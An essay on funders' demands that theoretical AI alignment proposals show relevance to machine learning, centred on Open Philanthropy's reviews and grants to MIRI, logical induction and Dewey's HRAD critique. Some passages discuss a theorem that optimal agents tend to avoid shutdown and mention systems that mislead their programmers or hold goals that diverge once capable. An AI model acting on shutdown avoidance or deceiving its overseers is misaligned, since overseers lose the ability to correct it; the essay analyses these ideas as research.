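# Requiring theoretical alignment proposals to show relevance to machine learning systems

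## What the relevance requirement asks of agent foundations research

A relevance requirement is a funder's demand that a theoretical research proposal explain how its results would help align machine learning systems. Funders of AI alignment research have made this demand in several forms over the past decade. It most affects agent foundations, a small branch of the field whose researchers mostly prove theorems about idealized reasoners and rarely work with trained models. Some of them think the demand misunderstands the purpose of their work. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that the experiments imaginable for the field would just be "checking a box on a bureaucratic form". A reply posted under the essay asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency that explains nothing about current AI systems or human beings. Both complaints have some merit, and how much depends on exactly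 what a funder asks for.

### The basic terms

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems. Engineers set up a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with a huge number of adjustable numbers, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly changes those numbers to reduce the error on some task. A language model, for instance, starts with random predictions and becomes good at predicting the next word of a text. Nobody specifies how it should reason or what it should aim for, and the final numbers are hard to interpret.

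Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, or, as Rice and Manheim (2022) put it in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, to "produce all and only the outcomes their creators want". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a small failure by an agent that researchers trained in a game where keys open chests. The agent learned the goal of collecting keys as well as opening chests, and in levels with plenty of keys it gathered keys and ignored the chests.

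Agent foundations is research on what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals well. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes it as a search for philosophical clarity and mathematical definitions of things like agency, optimization and abstraction. A typical question is how confident a reasoner should be that a 500-digit number is prime before it has had time to check. Ordinary probability theory can't answer this because it assumes the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The best-known agenda of this kind came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI uses the term highly reliable agent design (HRAD) for the part that seeks complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making.

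Much of this work aims at deconfusion, which means making a subject clear enough to reason about precisely before anyone builds a method. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, described it in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) as being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today avoid that confusion because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on.

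An idealized setting is a model that drops features of real systems in order to isolate a question. One example is a model of a reasoner that knows every consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) covers other features these models omit, for example that a real agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about and has to fit its model of that world inside itself. Idealization comes in degrees. The wiki entry *Ideal agent* says that one could study the ideal computable agent, or the ideal agent that must finish its calculations in reasonable time, and that nobody yet knows which versions will help with AI safety.

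### From an ideal reasoner to a trained network

The gap between theorems about agents and real neural networks is easiest to see when a theorem is true and sounds alarming. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that for most goals an agent might have, the best plan keeps the agent's options open and so avoids shutdown.

In a simplified case, an agent can switch itself off, which leaves it in the "off" state forever, or enter a room with two states and settle in either one. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three states. A patient agent goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there, and in four of the six cases that state is in the room. So most ways of assigning rewards favour staying on. The general theorem is, roughly, that if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures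 available after another, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

None of this is yet enough to predict what a language model will do. One reason is that the theorem is about optimal policies, the rules for choosing actions that collect as much reward as possible, while gradient descent only produces a network that did well enough in training. Turner himself made this point a year later with Tadepalli in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They noted that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal and that the real world is not fully observable, then studied a wider range of decision-makers, including random ones and ones that learn from their environment.

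The four-in-six figure is a share of reward assignments, and it would be a probability only if training were equally likely to produce each one. Thorstad objects that an agent pursues the values it has, not shuffled versions of them. He also shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller defines the states. If the modeller replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep forever, the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to count sheep. With five sheep states in the small example above, the highest reward falls on a sheep state in five cases out of seven. Either adding these states is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that they are much alike and value them similarly. In the second case, counting states is not a good guide to the agent's behaviour around shutdown either.

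Thorstad's objection seems right as a criticism of reading the theorem as a forecast, though it doesn't challenge the mathematics. To get a forecast, someone would have to add evidence about which goals training tends to produce. A relevance requirement is in effect a request for that evidence, or at least for a plan to find it.

### Relevant to what?

A funder who asks how a theory is relevant to machine learning could mean any of three things.

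*Relevance to today's models*, the easiest kind of relevance to verify, means that someone could apply the result to an existing system by running a test on it, changing its training, or checking a prediction against its behaviour.

*Relevance to future learned systems* means that the result concerns networks that deep learning will produce in the future. An example would be a theory of which goals gradient descent tends to instil as models grow more capable. The theorist has to say something true about training and data and can test it on small networks, but applying it to much more capable networks remains an extrapolation until those networks exist.

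*Relevance to any capable agent* means that the result holds for any agent that is competent enough, however it was built, including trained networks. Most agent foundations researchers have this kind of relevance in mind. In Arb Research's account of the field's theory of change (the steps by which research is meant to reduce risk), researchers would first understand agents and alignment in a way that doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. They would then find out what is impossible and what is necessary, and eventually use that to design safe systems.

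It would be easy to treat this last kind as an excuse for never looking at a real system. A theorem from Google DeepMind shows that it needn't be. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned how its world works. By a world model they mean an estimate, for each state and action, of the probability $P$ of ending up in each possible next state. They assume only competence: given any goal with up to $n$ steps in sequence, the agent succeeds with at least $(1-\delta)$ times the probability that the best possible agent would. The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Whichever branch it goes for, its choice carries information about which one it is likelier to achieve, and enough such choices pin down the probabilities. The error in the recovered estimate of $P$ is at most

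$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, that comes to about 0.24 when the agent can handle goals of 11 steps and about 0.07 when it can handle 101.

The argument doesn't require a neural network or an agent that maximizes anything, but it does assume that the environment is finite, has fixed rules, and allows every state to be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and acts deterministically. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. A language-model agent working through a company's files sees only a small part of its environment, so a reviewer could reasonably ask whether the theorem covers it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*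 (2026) addresses that question, and also derives a world model from less general agents than the original proof needed.

A theorist who claims that a result holds for any capable agent doesn't have to discuss gradient descent, but somebody still has to check that real systems meet the result's assumptions. Some assumptions are far easier to check than others. One can measure how often an agent completes ten-step tasks, but whether a language model acts optimally for some reward is much harder to determine, since it is not obvious what the reward would be. Richens and colleagues also ran their recovery method on agents that badly violated the competence assumption and still got accurate world models, which is the sort of evidence a sceptical reviewer would want.

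Some theory aims at none of the three. Rice and Manheim distinguish a theory good enough to build at least one well-understood AI system from a theory good enough to predict any system, including ones nobody understands. The first kind can succeed without applying to deep learning, provided that someone then builds AI in the new way. MIRI had hopes like this in 2018, when Soares described a search for new foundations for optimization as an alternative to gradient descent. A relevance requirement deliberately excludes such proposals. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the first dangerous systems get built. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, reported in 2016 that its advisers thought MIRI's agenda especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came through deep learning within 20 years. The leading systems of 2026 are all trained networks, so that scenario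 looks much more likely than it did in 2016, and the exclusion is easier to defend.

### How strong the demand is, and when it comes

A funder can treat relevance as an eligibility criterion, a scored criterion or a preference. If it is an eligibility criterion, a proposal must meet it before anyone considers the proposal's other merits. If it is scored, a proposal weak on relevance can make up the difference elsewhere. If it is a preference, it can only count in a proposal's favour. One call for proposals can use more than one of these. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), on technical AI safety, made realistic assumptions an eligibility criterion for theory about how networks learn, but listed contact with experiments as "nice to have" for research on the nature of agency.

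Timing matters about as much. At the application stage a theorist can usually offer only a theory of change, and Rice and Manheim note that a theory of change gets weaker with every assumption that has to hold. That is a legitimate reason to mark down a proposal that depends on many assumptions. But it is especially hard on deconfusion research, because the applicant is asking for money to find out what the right question is. On Soares's account, an applicant who could already state the problem precisely would have done half the work.

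Once the work is under way, a funder can ask for more. Researchers can test a claim on a small trained model, or drop an unrealistic assumption and check whether the proof still holds. Less than a year after the 2025 world-model theorem, a 2026 paper did the latter by extending the theorem to partly hidden environments. If funders had required theory to handle such environments before it could get any money, they would have excluded the 2025 result. Requiring this only in a project's second stage would not have excluded it.

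A funder can also wait and see whether later researchers use the work, but it then has to decide what counts as use. Later researchers may adopt a theory's question or vocabulary while ignoring its theorems (use of the concept), or they may rely on something the theory proved (use of the result). Soares acknowledged that MIRI didn't expect its solutions to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned system. Deconfusion research will therefore nearly always fail a review that counts only use of the result, though it will nearly always pass one that counts every borrowed word.

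### When the requirement is fair

A relevance requirement used as a test of impact has to meet two conditions. Proposals that pass should be more likely to prove useful than proposals that fail, or the test is uninformative. Useful proposals should also pass at about the same rate whether they are idealized or applied. A test that meets the first condition can still be biased against foundational questions, if reviewers reject useful idealized proposals more often than equally useful applied ones.

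In a hypothetical example, a funder receives 100 idealized proposals and 100 applied ones, and 10 in each group would prove useful.

| | Idealized | Applied |
|---|---|---|
| Would prove useful | 10 | 10 |
| Useful, and reviewers pass them | 6 | 9 |
| Not useful, and reviewers pass them | 18 | 27 |
| Total passed | 24 | 36 |
| Useful share of those passed | 25% | 25% |
| Useful proposals lost | 4 | 1 |

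The test is informative because, in both groups, picking at random would give the funder one useful project in ten, while picking from the proposals that pass gives it one in four. The test is also biased, since it rejects four in ten of the useful idealized proposals, compared with one in ten of the useful applied ones.

Among the rejected proposals, 4 of 76 idealized ones were useful, compared with 1 of 64 applied ones. Funders seldom find out what became of the people they turned down. A funder that follows up only its own grants would see the same success rate for both kinds of proposal and conclude that the test was even-handed.

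This funder shouldn't necessarily lower the bar for theory. If reviewers could pass nine of the useful idealized proposals and only 27 of the others, they would match the applied column, and the stricter treatment would have been a mistake. But idealized work may be harder to judge, and catching those three extra proposals might mean passing 40 useless ones. Fewer than one in five idealized grants would then be useful. A funder with money for only 20 projects can expect the same share of useful grants from either column, so being stricter on theory loses something only if useful theory is worth more than useful applied work or supplies something applied work can't.

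The bias could come from several places. Reviewers trained in machine learning may find an applied plan easier to follow and mistake that for a better chance of success. Applicants who already work with models can use the expected vocabulary without effort. Or the funder may ask for relevance to today's models when the proposal makes a claim about any capable agent. Theorists who answer honestly would then fail the requirement, while less honest ones would add an irrelevant experiment to meet it.

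## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether MIRI's agent foundations research was relevant to reducing risks from advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews it commissioned, and MIRI published its replies along with the predictions it had made beforehand. Ten years later, some of these judgements can be checked.

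### How the review worked

MIRI supplied five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra hire would contribute and partly because older work might have involved Paul Christiano, who was now one of the judges. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as whether a 500-digit number is prime). The other was about software that reasons about programs much like itself.

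Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, was one of four technical advisers, with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers of the same papers. They did not see the remaining result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially its relevance to building safer AI. Finally, the staff and advisers spent a day comparing their impressions.

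Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the outside reviewers only how novel and difficult the results were, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning under deductive limitations, meaning reasoning by someone who can't work out every consequence of what they know. He asked the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and, separately, how helpful further work of this kind would be for AI risk. Leaving the question of relevance to the advisers was sensible, since a logician can judge whether a theorem is hard without having an opinion about AI risk.

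Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the advisers' form. The form asked for the most likely ways that each paper could turn out to be relevant, or irrelevant, to "the safety of future ML systems". Open Philanthropy therefore wanted relevance to future learned systems but did not require results on an existing model.

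### What the reviewers concluded

The advisers generally didn't believe solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. Their strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. (Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Open Philanthropy called its overall view on relevance "particularly tentative" and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

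In the published reviews, an adviser objected that the guarantees in *Inductive Coherence*, one of the logical uncertainty papers, concern what a reasoner will do given enough time. With limited computing power, a system could satisfy the paper's condition and still express certainty about something it hadn't proved, while a system that missed a whole class of patterns could still be safe if it was suitably unsure about them. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training algorithm's systematic overestimates of how good its situation is.

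The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* wasn't sure why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, but speculated about a reason that applies directly to neural networks. Suppose engineers pick a family of models, such as very large networks, that is broad enough that it should contain an accurate one. They may still lack the computing power to find it. A theory of uncertainty caused by limited computation could then help the system estimate how unsure it should be. The adviser doubted that a broad family always contains the truth and would rather have built systems that tolerate being wrong, but still thought it worthwhile for someone to explore the approach.

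An applicant facing a relevance requirement should make the case for relevance, but in this review Dewey, one of the funder's advisers, had to make it. The papers weren't much help. Soares recalled that *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, the paper on self-reasoning software, left out the AI motivation entirely. Without Dewey's 100 hours of work, the review would have judged relevance largely from documents written for other purposes.

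Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, denied that MIRI expected advanced AI to work by proving theorems. He said its researchers used logic because it already has good tools for handling claims like "this program outputs 7". One adviser had objected that real systems would rely on heuristics. Soares answered that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. That is a good reply if trained networks approximate some ideal method of reasoning, but much of the disagreement between the two sides was about whether they do.

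The reviewers mostly found MIRI's progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. One outside reviewer said that any competent graduate student could derive the main results of *Asymptotic Convergence* in a day or two. Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, and found gaps in the proof, after which MIRI posted clarifications. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* got a much better review, and its outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project.

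Soares had sent Beckstead his predictions before any of this. For the three papers with public reviews, he gave these chances that an outside reviewer would call the work good, middling or bad:

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What the outside reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One found it not particularly interesting, the other was "not extremely impressed" |
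| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both were critical |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | The only reviewer was enthusiastic |

He predicted the general mood correctly but was wrong about the last paper. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, so the gaps in the *Asymptotic Convergence* proof count at least partly against that prediction.

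MIRI also made the stronger prediction that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had far more time to talk with its staff. If that was true, the poor reviews were weak evidence about progress. But a group doing poor research might make the same prediction. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction and said it saw no compelling alternative way to answer the question.

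One outside reviewer didn't believe that the methods in *Asymptotic Convergence* would lead to significant future work. In its response to the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable, but said that this paper and *Inductive Coherence* had led directly to logical induction. If logical induction counts as significant, the reviewer's forecast was wrong almost immediately.

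### The 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it mainly because of its strong reservations about MIRI's research.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI at all had little to do with the papers. MIRI was early to describe the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and the advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that it deserved some support for that. Funding it might also bring more technical people, with more varied approaches, into a small field. MIRI had started a second research agenda closer to machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate more highly. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Finally,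 Open Philanthropy might be wrong about the research, since few people were clearly qualified to judge it, and conventional funders were unlikely to pay for it.

Relevance was therefore not an eligibility criterion. MIRI did badly on it and still received its largest grant to date, though the grant could have been larger. Open Philanthropy planned to become stricter. After two years, it would probably want a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for relevance, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit, any one of which could be enough.

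### Logical induction

The two papers that led to logical induction dealt with different parts of the same problem. *Inductive Coherence* was about logical relations between claims. If two claims exclude each other, their probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 1, even before anyone knows which is true. *Asymptotic Convergence* was about patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 3 as a 5. Soares wrote that the simplest methods for respecting logical relations and for recognizing patterns turned out to be incompatible. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) derived both abilities from a single condition.

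They illustrate the difficulty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1+1=2" logically implies it, as it implies every mathematical truth. Under the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would therefore have to be as sure about the digit as about 1+1=2. But a person who hasn't calculated the digit should give the claim a probability of about 10%.

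Garrabrant and colleagues replace the perfect reasoner with a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ the reasoner posts a price for each statement, and a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner tries to get the prices about right long before the proofs arrive.

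A trader is a rule for finding mistakes in the prices. It uses past prices to set how many shares of which statements to buy or sell each day. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

The definition has to cope with the fact that most statements are still unsettled on any given day, so nobody knows what a trader's shares are worth. Let $T_i$ be the trade made on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and let $D_n$ be the theorems released by day $n$. Let $W$ be any way of labelling statements true or false that fits $D_n$ and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Under that labelling, the trader's net worth on day $n$ is $W(T_1+\dots+T_n)$. The trader exploits the market if the set

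$$\left\{\, W(T_1+\dots+T_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ fits } D_n \,\right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader never risks more than a fixed sum and has no ceiling on its gains. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent \$4.50 on shares that, as far as anyone has proved, might be worthless. That is the most the trader ever stands to lose. Once the proof is out, each share is worth \$1, so the trader is \$5 ahead on day 10, \$50 ahead on day 100 and \$500 ahead on day 1,000. The profit grows without limit, so this market fails the criterion. To stop this trader, the price has to approach \$1 quickly enough that the total profit stays finite. If the remaining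 gap halves every day after day 10, the trader never makes more than \$5.50.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose neither A nor B has a proof, but "A or B" does. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for \$5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of them must be true, so the shares are worth at least \$10 together. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat this without limit, so the two prices have to move until they add up to about \$1 or more. The criterion enforces logical relations this way, and it enforces patterns in much the same way. If the market kept charging 15 cents for "this digit is a 7" on digit after digit of π, a trader could keep selling and make an average of about five cents each time.

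To show that some set of prices can withstand every efficient trader, the proof combines all the traders into one "supertrader", giving each a limited budget and less weight the later it comes in the list. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, so could the supertrader. Each day the algorithm finds prices at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the definition forbids sudden jumps in a trader's behaviour, so a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, compares the result to older arguments that a rational person can't be persuaded to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. The new condition is weaker, because it only rules out unlimited losses to an efficient opponent.

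Logical induction is a long way from a usable program. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that no algorithm can tell in general how many days it will take for the price of a provable statement to come within a given distance of \$1. An outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had suspected a similar limit in that paper's method, and had said it made the method not terribly useful for approximating real probabilities. Logical induction is a much better theorem, but the objection still applies, because a real system has to act at some point and the theory gives no guarantee of how good its probabilities will be by then.

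Outside MIRI the paper got a warm but mixed reception. Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, called it sophisticated and hoped that mathematicians, economists and AI researchers would read it. Matt Leifer commented under the post that the paper solves a "pseudo problem". He argued that a rational person only has to refuse bets that they *believe* are sure to lose, so not knowing a theorem was never irrational. This explains why a mathematician may bet on an open conjecture, but it doesn't help them decide what odds to accept. The market criterion at least rules out odds that forever ignore an easily detectable pattern.

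### The 2017 renewal

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$3.75 million over three years, or \$1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had renewed and increased the funding sooner than it expected to.

Open Philanthropy's main reason for making a large grant in 2017 was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and by the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone with comparable credentials who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research. It said it wouldn't normally make such a grant to a lab on that basis alone, and that it also considered MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values, distinctive perspective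 and history in the field. The other main reason was that a large grant would now stand out less. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had worried that one would look like a strong endorsement, but by 2017 it had made several more grants in AI safety.

The favourable review seems to have been mostly about the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy introduced the review by recalling that it had struggled to evaluate "the technical quality of MIRI's research", and gave no argument from the reviewer about how logical induction would help to align a trained network. Open Philanthropy also said that, on balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical about the research's value. Dewey published his own essay that year, which put low odds on the theory ever applying to advanced systems and drew several replies.

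Still, the review led Open Philanthropy to consider it much better established that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That makes sense if the value of research depends on its chance of being relevant multiplied by its quality. Work on a theory with a 5% chance of ever applying to real systems may be worth funding if it is outstanding, but hardly if it is mediocre. The reviewer therefore didn't have to raise the 5% to justify a larger grant. But this means MIRI got the money without passing the relevance test that Open Philanthropy had described a year earlier.

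### The 20-year condition

The advisers' consensus about deep learning was a conditional claim about the years up to about 2036. Deep learning has succeeded, but neither its success nor a stall would be enough to settle whether the advisers were right.

Halfway through the period, the "if" part looks right so far. In 2016 no neural network could reliably write a working program from a plain description. By late 2026 trained networks do that routinely and carry out long software tasks with little supervision. This isn't yet a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but nearly ten years remain, and trained networks are the systems closest to causing one.

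How much that should lower anyone's opinion of MIRI's theory depends on how useful the theory would be if deep learning succeeds. Suppose one funder thinks the theory has a 20% chance of being useful if deep learning stalls and a 2% chance if it succeeds. When this funder's confidence in deep learning rises from 50% to 95%, the overall chance of usefulness falls from 11% to about 3%. For a second funder, who also says 20% if deep learning stalls but 15% if it succeeds, the same change in confidence lowers the overall chance only from about 18% to 15%. Evidence from the past decade has mostly been about whether deep learning would succeed, and it hasn't shown which funder is right about the theory's usefulness if it does.

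The success of trained networks doesn't settle that. They can evidently reason about mathematics and code without anyone building a logical inductor into them, but MIRI never claimed that engineers would need the theory to make AI capable. In 2016 Soares thought both sides agreed that, by default, people would have no principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought they disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding. Both sides predicted powerful and poorly understood networks, so the arrival of these networks doesn't favour either side.

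Soares also named a disagreement about how easily basic research could change what kind of transformative AI comes first. He thought it would be easier than the advisers did. So far the evidence is against him, because ten years later the leading laboratories are all still training neural networks. Anyone who valued logical induction mainly as a step towards a different, more understandable kind of AI should value it a good deal less than in 2016, but those who valued it as a way to understand any capable reasoner have less reason to change their minds.

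That second person would still want to see the theory used, and there are few examples of that. Agent foundations researchers have kept working on the concept. *Market Logic I*, for example, sums up logical induction as "build a prediction market" and examines which of its features depend on the assumption of classical logic, but it extends the theory rather than applying the result to a trained network. The adviser's 2016 suggestion that a theory of computational error could help very large networks judge their own uncertainty remains a more direct route to relevance than anything in the papers MIRI submitted.

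## The 2017 estimate that MIRI's agent theory would rarely apply

In mid-2017 Daniel Dewey estimated a 10% chance that MIRI's theory of highly reliable agent design (HRAD), if it reached maturity, would be very helpful to people building aligned AI. The estimate comes from *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), an essay he wrote in his own name while leading Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. He expected parts of the essay to be wrong. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff had sent him conflicting comments, and he decided to publish a clear snapshot of his views instead of revising the essay indefinitely.

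### MIRI's case for HRAD

Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp statement of why HRAD mattered so much, so he wrote his own version of the argument:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and for many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, designers will probably make lots of mistakes.
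3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make an advanced system catastrophically misaligned.
4. So designers without such an account will probably cause a catastrophe, and the right way to avoid one is to start by working out the account.

A satisfying account in his sense would describe a whole agent pursuing a goal in the world, but need not address efficiency. Ideally, it would also explain why no other description is as good.

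Soares thought this was a decent summary but reworded the claim about minor mistakes. He meant that some design choices that look small early on make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He didn't think the code had to be free of bugs. He expected that a careful team that failed would most likely get stuck, either unable to build general AI at all or unable to fix a system it could easily tell was misaligned. That is easier to believe than Dewey's version. It is also less frightening, because a team that can see the problem can choose not to deploy the system.

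Dewey and Soares also disagreed about what HRAD was for. Dewey thought it was meant to protect against problems that nobody had foreseen. Soares replied that MIRI was concerned with many foreseeable failures, such as a system that has reasons to mislead its programmers, or one whose goal matches the intended goal only while the system is weak. Rice and Manheim quote his explanation that HRAD should help "in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes". For example, a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would happen if one acted differently) might make AI easier to understand in general, and so help with both of these failures. Dewey said he had previously thought that failure modes were the wrong way to understand HRAD. If he could still be unsure about this after 100 hours of work, an ordinary grant reviewer would have little chance of working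 it out from a ten-page proposal.

Dewey accepted much of the argument. He agreed that existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfying, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless they had a description of it that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that HRAD would produce that description.

### Why Dewey doubted that the theory would apply

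His own argument can continue the list:

5. HRAD can help only if engineers can apply its finished theory to the first advanced AI systems.
6. They probably won't be able to, especially if those systems resemble today's.
7. Few AI researchers strongly support HRAD, which is some evidence against it.
8. Another approach, training AI to reason as people do, will probably work well enough to leave HRAD little to add.
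9. So HRAD probably won't help much, even if its researchers finish it.

Dewey expected the theory to be hard to apply mainly because there was no precedent. HRAD aims at what he called complete axiomatic descriptions, which are sets of principles that are attractive in themselves and fully determine some aspect of reasoning. He had found no case where such a description helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or design a system without the problem. The closest existing work was Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones, and AIXI, an ideal agent that plans using those predictions. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but this was a use of the concept, and he knew of no one who had used the result itself.

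Soares thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He offered Bayes on probability, Shannon on information and Turing on computation as better examples of useful basic theory. Bayesian arguments help engineers choose tools and see whether they are making progress, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. These examples show that abstract theory can matter to machine learning, but they are famous successes, and a fair estimate would also count the elegant theories that engineers never used. They also differ from what Dewey was criticizing, since Bayes's rule is useful even to someone who has no complete theory of rational agents. If HRAD's value lies in parts that are useful on their own, the lack of precedent is a weaker objection, and the next question is which part somebody could use now.

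A commenter on the essay suggested temporal logic as a more modest precedent. Programs that run several processes at once tend to fail in confusing ways, for example when two processes wait for each other forever. Temporal logic lets a programmer state a requirement exactly, such as "a process that requests a resource will eventually get it", and check a design against it. It covers only one part of the program's behaviour. A similarly limited role seems like a realistic hope for agent theory, but nobody writes the reasoning inside a neural network the way programmers write concurrent programs, so someone would first have to find the part of the network that the requirement is about.

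Dewey had a related worry about modern networks. In principle, one can describe a network that learns to predict its inputs as a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description may not help explain how the network works or when it will fail. The principles may also require too much computation to follow exactly, so engineers would have to approximate them and might lose the properties that made them attractive. Logical induction already has this problem. Dewey admitted that he hadn't gathered evidence on how often approximations fail in this way.

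In the comments, Dewey proposed looking at AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The rules of Go determine which moves are good, but the full calculation is far too long, so the program has to estimate the result of a computation it can't finish. This is an example of logical uncertainty in a working system, and a researcher could ask whether HRAD predicts where the estimates go wrong. This seems a very fair relevance requirement, because the theorist wouldn't have to build anything and Dewey would have learned something from either answer. He said that attempts to use complete descriptions on real systems would be most likely to make him more optimistic.

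The shortage of advocates is weaker evidence. Dewey took the unenthusiastic 2016 reviews to mean that HRAD was probably not good basic science, because he expected a reasonable number of outside researchers to recognize good basic science even in an unfamiliar style. He considered the possibility that MIRI's odd writing style and distance from universities had put people off. He believed this had happened in decision theory, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously told him that MIRI had made a significant advance which most philosophers had overlooked. But he had no comparable group of AI researchers vouching for HRAD. He also noted that other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify values, had attracted prominent researchers, so MIRI's reputation alone couldn't explain the lack of interest.

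One comment questioned the choice of judges because all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and two worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also funded OpenAI, apparently without asking HRAD researchers to criticize that grant. Another commenter replied that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better. That is a good defence of Christiano as a judge of HRAD, but it doesn't address the uneven treatment of the two grants, which could make a funder stricter on theory without noticing.

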